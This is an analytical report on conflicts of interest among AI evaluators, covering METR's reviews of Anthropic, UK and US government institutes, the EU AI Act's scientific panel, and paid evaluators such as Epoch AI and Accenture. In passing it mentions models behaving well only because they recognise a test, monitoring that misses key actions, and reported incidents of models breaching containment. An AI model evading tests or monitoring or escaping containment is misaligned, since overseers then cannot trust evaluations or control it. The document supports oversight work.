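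Gyges's most serious objection concerns social connections that METR itself had disclosed. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require people with such ties to step aside. METR's funding also has indirect links to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, used to fund METR's parent organisation. METR has also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

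Karnofsky was also one of four co-authors on the first Anthropic report that METR reviewed. None of this shows that a METR reviewer was lenient, but METR's bar on donations from AI company employees doesn't cover such links. A foundation financed by Anthropic's investors can still fund METR through an intermediary. Gyges suspects that the parties intended the RAND money for METR all along but admits having no proof.

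METR's own statements partly support the social objection. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of misalignment risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its process and some of its judgment calls. This is more worrying than the shared office because it is an actual effect on METR's work, and it would still apply if METR hired people who had never met anyone from Anthropic. However, METR's decision to publish the admission suggests that it was not trying to hide its dependence.

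A shared outlook may matter as much as friendship. METR's staff and Anthropic's safety researchers mostly belong to the same small community, which has worried for years about AI escaping human control. METR therefore has a strong reason to look for that danger, but less reason to notice one that the whole community has neglected. Friends can still criticise each other's work quite harshly when they think the stakes are high, as the May and October reviews suggest.

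METR's small staff is a more serious objection. Gyges puts it at about 35 people, few of whom work on evaluations, while Anthropic employs thousands. Small teams can still find a lot when they pick a narrow question. One person found new gaps in Anthropic's monitoring within three weeks, and the equivalent of two and a half people estimated how fast the company was progressing. But these results don't show what share of the problems METR found, and six people inside Anthropic can't follow everything its staff and models do. More funding should help, though METR also has to use it to investigate other companies.

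Gyges's last point is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. This may be the most important point, though Gyges treats it as the least, because it affects how METR behaves in every other respect. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisor. METR's October terms protect what it publishes about a review under way, but they don't oblige Anthropic to agree to another. The main deterrent is embarrassment, because Anthropic has announced the arrangement so publicly that people would notice if it ended soon after a critical report. They would be less likely to notice a gradual increase in refused requests unless METR published a count of them.

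METR has not overstated its role. It said nobody should consider it to have "audited" AI companies' models in its early work with them. Cotra also thought in September that it was too early to talk of auditing, because companies' safety claims were still too vague to verify. It was Amodei who made the comparison with banking. Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's powers, but that is a better reason for governments to appoint their own reviewers than for Anthropic to stop giving METR access.

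### What a record of disagreement shows

METR's record shows that it would not approve just anything from Anthropic. METR found the February report's reasoning inadequate, published a damaging review while Anthropic held a veto, and in November corrected the impression Anthropic had given of its own speed. Anthropic responded to the May criticism by giving METR more access, whereas a company looking for flattery would have chosen another reviewer.

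The record is weaker evidence on the most important questions, which are whether METR would hesitate to report that Anthropic's newest model was too dangerous to use, and how Anthropic would treat such a report. Nobody knows the answer to either. In four of the five rounds METR accepted that the risk was low, and in the May round it criticized how well Anthropic had supported its conclusion. METR may have been right every time. But Anthropic can tolerate criticism of its arguments, and can even benefit from it, because occasional criticism makes METR's later agreement more convincing.

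METR's agreement that the risk is low is weaker evidence if METR would often agree even when Anthropic was wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that an outsider is 80% confident that the risk is low, and that METR would agree 95% of the time if it is. If METR would also agree 60% of the time when the risk was not low, because it had seen only Anthropic's report, its agreement should raise the outsider's confidence only to 86%. If better access cut that 60% to 10%, METR's agreement should raise it to 97%. The October reviewers had doubts about Anthropic's methods, so their verdict is closer to the first case.

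The choice of reviewer also affects this calculation. Suppose a company could pick from several competent evaluators, some of whom would wrongly agree with it 10% of the time and others 60% of the time. It could end up with one of the second group just by preferring people it found reasonable, because people usually find those who agree with them reasonable. This could happen without bribery or any wish for a dishonest result. METR's criticisms make it less likely that Anthropic chose such a reviewer, but they don't rule it out.

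Having Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the reviewer would address the problem more directly than further evidence of METR's good character. Even if the trustees chose METR, the managers whose work was under review would no longer decide who judged it. The trustees, who elect a majority of the company's board, can already request an external review of a risk report, but according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they had not done so for the August report. The trust is still part of Anthropic, so this arrangement would fall well short of appointment by a government, but outsiders could easily check whether the trustees had chosen the reviewer.

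## Government AI reviewers recruited from the companies they test

Anthropic can stop working with METR whenever it likes, but no company can dismiss a government-appointed official. However, governments need reviewers who understand the most advanced AI models, and many people with that knowledge gained it at the companies that build the models.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ staff to test models. The European Union has a panel of 60 outside experts who advise the officials enforcing its AI law.

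### The UK AI Security Institute

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers are responsible for it and its staff follow civil service rules. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and hired from AI companies early on. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Its first chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic. When he took charge of the taskforce that preceded the institute, the government said he would sell his personal holdings in companies building AI models.

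Civil servants must declare shareholdings and other business interests that their official work could affect. The department can then tell them to sell the shares or stay out of a decision. Someone who left Google with listed shares can sell them easily, but someone who left a private company may have to wait until the company arranges a sale. Departments publish some of their most senior officials' interests, but a research scientist's declaration normally stays within the department, so outsiders can often find out where she used to work but not whether she still owns shares in the company.

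For up to two years after leaving, civil servants may need permission to take an outside job. The government can attach conditions, such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. Junior staff need permission only if the job raises a particular concern, such as past official dealings with the new employer. Someone who had spent two years testing a company's models would have had such dealings. But the person's old department decides most of these cases itself, and it has a reason to be lenient, because engineers will be less willing to accept a civil service salary if leaving is difficult.

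The institute has mostly relied on companies to give it access voluntarily, and this affects what it publishes. In May 2024 it released test results for five models that it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It reported that simple tricks could get around the safeguards of all five models, but it did not name the companies that made the models. Later reports named some models, including a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the institute tested with its US counterpart.

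The detailed terms of access have mostly stayed private, so when a report leaves something out, outsiders can't tell whether the institute was protecting the public or a company had the right to demand the omission. The institute could solve much of this problem by disclosing companies' cuts, as METR does.

### Leadership of the US centre since 2024

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the department wanted it to be the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. The centre has no regulatory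 power over the companies, so it needs their goodwill, as METR does.

Elizabeth Kelly became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024 after working on economic policy at the White House. She left a year later and joined Anthropic. There is no sign that she favoured the company while in office, but a director who can expect such a job offer has a reason to avoid displeasing potential employers.

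In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic. He was out within days, and accounts differ about why. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official told the Daily Signal only that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still joining. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

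If the Post was right, the White House treated a past job as disqualifying, though federal ethics rules do not. It may have feared that Burns would favour Anthropic or disliked the company. Outsiders can't tell which, because the department didn't publish a reason or say what limits it had placed on his work.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had no such tie. He had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, and had previously run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Fall resigned in July after three months, leaving the centre without a permanent head. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became the centre's acting director.

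Raman was dean of engineering at Purdue University. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) lists his research subjects as atomic force microscopy, human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing, and describes him as still running both organisations in September. His background makes a financial tie to an AI developer less likely. He doesn't need to test models himself, but he probably depends more than Burns would have on staff to interpret test results, so their ties to AI developers matter more.

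### What US officials must sell and when they must step aside

The federal conflict of interest statute bars officials from matters that affect their own finances, but ethics regulations exempt small holdings in listed companies, up to $15,000 when the matter concerns a specific company. The exemption doesn't cover shares in an unlisted AI company, whatever their value. An evaluator who owns such shares must sell them, stay out of matters that affect the company or get a waiver.

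New officials should also normally stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year, unless an ethics official authorises them to take part. The period is two years if the employer gave them a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning of the government job. Burns would probably have had to leave Anthropic's models to his deputies until 2027. This is a serious limit on a director, much more than on one evaluator among many, because the centre has only a handful of companies to test.

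Officials looking for another job must step aside from matters affecting a prospective employer. After they leave, they can never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter in which they played a substantial part, and senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year. These rules still allow an evaluator to work for a company she tested, as long as someone else deals with the government.

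Senior officials' financial disclosures are public, but most other employees who must report their finances do so confidentially. An outsider can therefore check what shares the director owns, but usually not what shares the person who ran the tests owns.

### Paul Christiano's beliefs and ties

In April 2024 the Commerce Department made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US institute. He had led a safety research team at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded METR's parent organisation. The month before his appointment, the news site VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over it. Its anonymous sources said the staff feared that his links to effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity. Effective altruists try to work out which causes do the most good, and many worry about human extinction. Christiano had said in a 2023 interview that there was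 perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking over and many or most people dying.

That belief is not a conflict of interest, because Christiano would not have become richer if a test had shown a model to be dangerous. Such a result might have helped his reputation, but anyone who has made a public forecast might gain in the same way.

His estimate isn't clearly a bias either. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 to 20% thinks it probably won't happen, and he could have reached that figure by studying the evidence. It would be a bias if no test result could have changed his mind, but his critics would have needed to show that from how he treated evidence, not from the people he associated with.

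His ties to developers raised a separate problem. He had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until that April, when he stepped down to take the government job. Trustees can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, so the role left him with no shares to sell. The one-year rule covers organisations that an official has served as a trustee, but the trust and the company are legally separate. An ethics official would have had to decide whether the rule barred him from working on Anthropic's models.

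Recusal could have dealt with his tie to Anthropic, but not with the complaint about his beliefs. Those beliefs applied to every advanced model, so he would have had to recuse himself from the entire job. A more practical safeguard would be to publish, before a test, which results would count as dangerous. Evaluators could not then raise or lower the threshold to fit their expectations after seeing the results.

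### How the EU chooses its scientific panel

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A scientific panel advises the office. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* lets the Commission choose up to 60 panel members through an open call. They serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission also appoints the chair, on the panel's recommendation, and can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality.

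At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each country in this group should have one to three members, unless it has no suitable applicant or the panel would lack some needed expertise. Zenner (2025), a European Parliament adviser writing in a personal capacity, doubted in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have someone ready to advise on the most advanced models. Zenner wanted the Commission to use the exceptions and pick the best people. The quotas may still make the panel more independent as a side effect, since most leading developers are American and so are many of the people who have worked for them.

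The final rule on the independence of the EU's scientific panel is weaker than the draft. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) quotes the draft as barring experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The council wanted the rule to state explicitly that anyone who declared a conflict was ineligible. The final regulation instead bars members from being employed by a provider, or in a contractual relationship with one, during their term. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) also says this narrowed the original condition.

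A person can therefore leave OpenAI one day and apply the next. Keeping shares doesn't automatically rule anyone out, though the Commission can refuse the candidate. The rule also doesn't cover some people whose employers deal with developers. A member whose nonprofit has signed an access agreement with Anthropic may have no contract with Anthropic herself, though her work depends on that agreement.

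The declaration form in European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) is more thorough than the ban. Candidates must report:

- jobs, consulting and unpaid posts in the field over the past five years
- research support over the same period, including support for the institution they belong to
- current investments above €10,000 in any one company, or with at least 5% of the votes
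- relevant interests of their spouse, parents and children
- expert testimony they gave for an organisation, and posts in which they defended an opinion in the field

The last item covers money and also bias, which the American statute doesn't cover. A declared interest doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. If the Commission finds a conflict, it may reject the candidate or keep the member out of certain discussions, drafting or votes. It publishes the declarations of everyone it appoints, but asks search engines not to list them.

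ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) called for stricter treatment of conflicts of interest. It argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to gain influence, so the Commission could only avoid conflicts, not manage them. It also warned that a developer could challenge an unwelcome decision in court if the panel behind it wasn't impartial, and cited a March 2024 drug case in which such a challenge succeeded. A reviewer's conflict can therefore help the company even if she votes against it.

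### Who can read a company's evidence

The panel cannot demand documents directly from a developer. The Commission may appoint one member as rapporteur for a task, along with two contributors. If the rapporteur needs information from a company, a third of the panel (20 members on a full panel) must first authorise a request to the AI Office. The rapporteur must show that a refusal would prevent the task and that the request covers no more than necessary.

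The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete request, but it can pause this period by asking for more detail. If the Office agrees to the request, the Commission asks the company for the information, and only the rapporteur and the two contributors get access, for a limited time. If the Office refuses, it gives its reasons to the panel but not to the public. ICCL had asked for a deadline and for publication of these decisions, but the final text includes only the deadline.

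The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. An alert lets the Commission request information, evaluate the model and ask for changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members can start work on an alert whenever they like, whereas the US biosecurity board had to wait for the government to give it a subject. But panel members receive fees only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they would not be paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

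An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 votes on a full panel. If only three members have read the evidence for it, at least 28 of those votes must come from members who haven't. They would have to trust their three colleagues, much as the biosecurity board's members had to trust the intelligence briefing in 2012. A vote of 40 to 20 might then reflect the rapporteur's persuasiveness more than the model itself.

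The regulation doesn't mention minority views. It leaves further voting rules to the panel's rules of procedure, which need the agreement of the secretariat that the Commission provides. These rules can include a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline, so members who don't respond count as agreeing. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, leaving out confidential business information, trade secrets and information about the EU's strategic interests, but it doesn't have to publish vote counts. If 30 of the 60 members voted for an alert, the proposal would fail and the public might never learn of it.

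Article 68 of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, forbids members of the scientific panel to take instructions from anyone when carrying out their tasks. A member who dissents can therefore vote as she likes, but she has no guaranteed way to explain her vote to the public.

### The first panel

The Commission named all 60 members on 1 June 2026. Its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), calls them "world-leading". The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists their names and nationalities. All 27 EU countries have at least one member, so the Commission did not use the exceptions that allow it to leave countries out. Eleven members, one fewer than the maximum, come from outside the EU, Iceland and Norway. They include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher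 on AI risk, as chair.

Most members work in academia, but Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, which has ties to Anthropic. Outsiders can read the members' declarations of interest to judge their independence, but they can't do this for most government evaluators in London or Washington.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the requests that month. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what they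 had changed since.

The Commission's account of that meeting, on 23 November, mentions no qualified alert. The panel may still have issued or considered one, since it's unclear whether the duty to publish opinions covers alerts. The panel had also existed for less than six months and was still deciding what to work on.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
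| Who appoints | Science department | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Shares in a developer | Department may order a sale or recusal | Sale, recusal or waiver | Commission decides case by case |
| Recent job at a developer | Case by case | Normally a year's recusal | Allowed once it has ended |
| Later job at a developer | May need permission for up to two years | Allowed, with limits on lobbying | No rule after the term ends |
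| Interests the public can read | Those of some senior officials | Those of senior officials | Those of all members |

The EU discloses the most about its reviewers' interests but restricts their next jobs the least. The light restrictions partly reflect the kind of work, since panel members keep their careers elsewhere and a two-year ban on industry jobs would be a heavy burden on someone who reads a few documents a year. They are harder to defend for the three members who read a company's confidential files.

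### The case for hiring former developer staff

People who want governments to recruit from AI companies usually argue that hardly anyone else can read the evidence. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Reviewers who can't interpret a developer's internal evidence will miss important problems.
2. People learn to interpret it mainly by working for a developer.
3. Governments can't get the same understanding from academics, or by questioning developer staff as witnesses.
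4. Rules can keep former employees' ties from doing more harm than their knowledge does good.

Reviewers need expertise. A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, and a monitoring system may look thorough on paper but miss the actions that matter. Someone who has never trained or monitored a model might not think to check for either problem.

How much reviewers benefit from having worked at an AI developer depends on the task. Judging whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen takes a biologist, and judging whether the model can break into a network takes a security expert, but neither needs to have worked at OpenAI. Zenner thought the EU panel needed independent evaluators who had uncovered models' abilities and risks while working outside the leading companies. But outsiders rarely see training records, unreleased models or internal monitoring,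 so former staff have an advantage in reviewing that evidence.

Former employees' inside knowledge of a developer goes out of date. Someone who left two years ago may never have used the methods behind the company's current models. Former staff are therefore most valuable as reviewers just after they leave, when their ties to the company are also strongest.

A government could instead invite developer staff as witnesses and let independent reviewers judge what they say. The bird flu case suggests that this works badly on its own, because the US biosecurity board couldn't easily tell what its witnesses had left out. WHO's review of smallpox research is a better model, in which specialists wrote the technical account and a panel from outside the field judged it. An AI institute could have former developer staff explain the evidence and let people with no ties to developers reach the verdict.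 It would then need far fewer former staff, and none of them would need to be in charge.

ICCL and Zenner disagreed most about whether rules can control experts' ties to AI companies. ICCL thought any conflict of interest should exclude an expert and that the Commission would have no trouble finding 60 people without one. Zenner thought research grants or testing contracts were acceptable if enough members had no such ties and the panel as a whole was impartial.

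Zenner's standard seems more realistic for a field this small, but the EU's access rules undermine it. Suppose 15 of the 60 members have industry ties, which would leave the panel as a whole fairly balanced. If the Commission picked the three readers at random, there would still be a 15% chance that at least two had ties. The chance is probably higher in practice, because the Commission will choose them largely for expertise. The three readers need to be balanced too, because the other 57 members can't check their work.

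### What a waiting period, a sale of shares or recusal would cure

The objections to former developer staff concern four different ties, and no single rule deals with all of them.

| Tie | Waiting period | Sale of shares | Recusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained shares | No | Yes | Yes, if it also covers competitors |
| Friendships | Partly | No | Yes, if the friends are all at one company |
| Hope of returning | Only if it comes after government service | No | Only once job talks begin |
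| Shared assumptions | Hardly | No | No |

Stock ownership is the easiest conflict of interest to remove. If an evaluator still owns $2 million of her former employer's stock, and a damning report would cut its value by 5%, writing that report would cost her $100,000. Selling the stock removes the conflict. Making her wait a year before starting would not help, because she would still own the shares.

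If a reviewer still owns shares in her old company, recusing herself from its models isn't enough, because a harsh report on a competitor could make her shares more valuable. Recusal also doesn't make the remaining reviewers neutral. If a team of twelve has four people from each of three developers, and each steps aside when their old company comes up, every model is left with eight reviewers who used to work for its developer's competitors. They may be tougher on it, or they may be more generous, as drug advisers with ties to competitors were.

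Friendships are harder to deal with because people in this field change companies often and many live in the same few cities. After a few years, an evaluator may have friends at every developer. If she had to step aside whenever a close friend ran the training of the model under review, she could be left with nothing to do. A waiting period helps a little because some contacts fade, but it also uses up the months when her knowledge is freshest. A more practical rule would require her to declare close friendships and prevent her from being the only person to assess a friend's work.

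Unlike a waiting period before government service, one afterwards can reduce the influence of an evaluator's hope of returning to industry, because she knows that no company she has tested can hire her straight away. But if an institute tests every leading developer, the restriction would shut its staff out of much of their profession. A government could limit the ban to companies whose models the evaluator had personally assessed, and pay her salary while it lasts.

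American recusal rules apply only once an official starts looking for a job, but an evaluator, like a drug adviser, can hope for one long before that. This hope doesn't always make reviewers lenient. A developer might prefer to hire the evaluator who found the most flaws in its model, so that she finds the next ones privately, but it would be less keen on one who had advised the government to stop a release. The temptation to be lenient is therefore weakest for technical findings and strongest for the final recommendation, which is another reason to leave that recommendation to people who don't want to work for a developer.

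These rules don't remove the assumptions people picked up in earlier jobs. Former developer staff may assume that a model is safe to release if it passes the tests their old company used, or that someone will build the next model anyway, so the only useful question is how. They can hold these views even if they own no shares, have no friends in the industry and don't want to return to it. People who have spent years worrying about AI takeover have assumptions of their own, and a body that hired only from developers and organisations like METR would have many reviewers with one set of assumptions or the other.

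The remedy is to appoint people who trained in other fields, such as aviation safety investigators, hospital statisticians or security auditors. They will ask some naive questions, but also some that insiders no longer think to ask, as the outsiders on WHO's smallpox panel did. The EU's call allows for a wide range of expertise, from human rights to cyberattacks, and the panel's 60 members hold 37 nationalities. However, nationality is a poor guide to outlook, and judging how varied the panel is would require reading each member's CV.

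## Paid and contracted AI evaluators

When no government sends reviewers, an AI developer usually picks and hires its own evaluator. METR refuses payment from AI companies, but other evaluators accept it. Paid evaluators can still do honest work, and companies have long paid their own accountants. But an evaluation contract gives the developer several ways to influence the result, and outsiders can seldom read the contract.

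### Where the contract creates dependence

The developer decides what it wants tested and approaches a firm or nonprofit it thinks can do the job. They agree on a scope, a fee, a deadline and confidentiality terms. The evaluator gets access to the model, runs its tests and sends the developer a draft report. The developer comments on the draft and may have the right to cut parts of it or block its publication. Finally, one of them publishes the result, sometimes as a few paragraphs in the developer's report on the model.

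The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, lists three uses for outside assessments: confirming a company's safety claims, adding an independent method and supplying expertise. A company that hires a virologist only to learn about viruses has good reason to choose a candid one. If it also wants to show her report to the public, it has a conflict of interest, because it benefits from a favorable report.

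A fixed fee does little harm by itself, because the evaluator keeps it whatever she finds, but future fees matter more. Suppose an evaluator charges $300,000 per model and the developer plans six more releases. If a harsh report cuts her chance of getting that work from 90% to 60%, it costs her $540,000 on average, more than the fee for the report. A ban on payments that depend on the findings wouldn't cover these future fees, since nobody has promised them to her.

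An evaluator can earn more from other services to a client than from the evaluation itself. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who handled the account depended on it heavily. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts in accounts that Andersen had approved.

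A developer can control the text of a review without paying for it. Anthropic paid nothing for the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues but could have vetoed it. Confidentiality terms can even hide a contract's existence.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, built a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath and kept them secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them. A leak wouldn't endanger the public, but as with withheld hazard data, outsiders had to trust the people who could see the problems.

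OpenAI had paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, but Epoch didn't mention OpenAI in its first paper on the benchmark, released on 7 November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath when earlier models had scored less than 2%. In a version of the paper from the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark.

More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for the FrontierMath benchmark. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the web forum LessWrong, in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that Epoch hadn't told them about OpenAI's role. The Decoder reports that the mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements covering only the problems themselves, and that most thought only Epoch would use their work. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote that six contributors had told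 her they didn't know about OpenAI's special access, and that most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to much of the data until around the launch of o3. He wrote that Epoch "should have negotiated harder" for the right to tell its contributors.

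The hidden access was the more serious problem. A sponsor that holds the questions and answers can train a model on them, perhaps by accident. The December note of thanks didn't reveal that OpenAI held them. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement not to use the problems for training, but outsiders can't check such an agreement.

Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that when it announced its partnership with OpenAI in December, it still had not explained who owned the data. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned both the problems and their solutions. Epoch was preparing another 50 and would keep those solutions to itself. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they joined, and to tell the public from the outset. OpenAI remained a client and commissioned a further set of harder problems.

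Some evidence suggests that the money didn't make Epoch loyal to OpenAI. In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, lower than the score OpenAI had reported. An evaluator loyal to OpenAI would have been very unlikely to volunteer that result. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the company had tested a different version with more computing power, and on an earlier set of problems.

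The confidentiality clause caused harm earlier, when people reading about o3's score couldn't have known to ask about the sponsor. A report that names no sponsor is therefore poor evidence that there wasn't one. Readers need an explicit statement of who paid and who saw the data, so that the evaluator can be held accountable if the statement turns out to be false.

### Accenture's work for Anthropic

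On 18 September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, an Accenture business, leads the work and will attack models to find weaknesses, look for misalignment and test safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

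Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source exists yet. Anthropic is candid in admitting this, but Accenture still depends on its money.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the fee. Stanciuc also reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Much of Accenture's income comes from helping other businesses install products like Claude, so a report that Claude was unsafe would be bad for its own sales.

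Accenture's size helps a little, because $200 million a year of evaluation work would be roughly 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. It also sells services built on competitors' models, and the drug committee studies suggest that advisers with several clients lean less towards any one of them. But Andersen was large too, and Accenture's size matters less than how much Faculty, and the managers who will want the contract renewed, depend on Anthropic.

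It's also unclear how much of Accenture's work the public will see. Anthropic announced that METR will publish its own risk assessments. When it hired Accenture, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings.

### SecureBio and the problem of reviewing one's own tests

In October Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. SecureBio is a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics and tests whether AI models know enough virology to help someone cause one. Coefficient Giving, the funder with indirect links to Anthropic, has donated to it. It is much harder to find out whether Anthropic pays SecureBio, and which of them decides what to publish, than it is to find out the same about METR or Accenture.

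SecureBio has worked with Anthropic before. Anthropic used several SecureBio tests in its May 2025 report on its Claude Opus 4 model, including one of whether a model could design DNA that gets past the checks at companies that make DNA to order. Faculty helped build other biology tests for the same report. Both organisations therefore know Anthropic's methods well, but if either now had to judge whether Anthropic's biology testing was good enough, it would be assessing some of its own work. Accountants treat this as a threat to independence even when no extra money is involved.

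SecureBio has tested models for OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so it probably doesn't depend on a single developer. There is more reason to keep its findings secret than any others in this field, because a transcript of a model giving good advice on growing a virus is itself dangerous. SecureBio could still safely publish its fee, the terms of its contract and whether Anthropic had cut anything.

### What the law requires of financial auditors

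Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron, a listed American company still pays its own auditor, but a committee of its board must hire the auditor and set the fee. Directors on that committee can't take consulting fees from the company. The auditor can't keep the company's books, design its financial software or provide several other services. The partner in charge must hand over the audit after five years. A firm also can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit at that firm within the previous year.

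Securities regulations also ban fees that depend on the findings, along with most direct business relationships between auditor and client, though the auditor may buy the client's products as an ordinary customer. Under rules like these, Accenture could presumably keep using Claude Code, but the joint business group would almost certainly disqualify it.

Companies publicly disclose what they paid their auditor, with separate figures for the audit and other services. A company that changes auditors must also report whether it disagreed with the old one about the accounts in the past two years. AI companies don't have to make similar disclosures about their evaluators. If Anthropic had to report such disagreements whenever it ended an evaluator's access, dropping a critic quietly would be much harder.

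These rules haven't made audits reliable. Inspectors found significant deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023. They pick riskier audits to examine, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Auditors also have detailed accounting standards to check the client against, an advantage that evaluators lack.

### AEF-1 and the evaluators who wrote it

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. One of the twelve, the nonprofit Transluce, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Evaluators are in effect writing their own rules, as accountants did for decades.

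AEF-1 requires an evaluator to publish and follow a conflict of interest policy, though developers can still choose and pay their evaluators. Transluce designed its *Independence and Transparency Policy* to meet the AEF-1 requirement, and the policy shows how much outsiders can learn from such a document. Transluce has done no paid evaluations, but in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from donations by Anthropic employees and another 6% from donations by OpenAI employees, all of which METR would have refused. Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including one held through a spouse or dependant, from evaluating that developer's systems.

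The figures are precise and useful, but Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. The 32% would therefore exclude a donation from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier with $50 million in shares, even though a bad report on Anthropic could cost that donor a lot of money.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard is full of such gaps. He objects that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that it is too lenient about family and friendship ties, and that it lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Most of these gaps would be easy to close. Auditors already have rules about former employers, and the EU asks members of its scientific panel about their relatives.

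However, no evaluators' standard can solve the problem he complains about with future access, which METR also has. Only the developer, or a law that binds the developer, can guarantee that an evaluator will be invited back after a harsh report.

He also points out that AEF-1 requires disclosure of a competitor's stake in an evaluator but doesn't expressly rule out control by the competitor. In November OpenAI signed up four outside assessors, including Goodfire, a startup that had taken an investment from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic in 2025. A small investment isn't control, but readers of Goodfire's findings on OpenAI should know about it.

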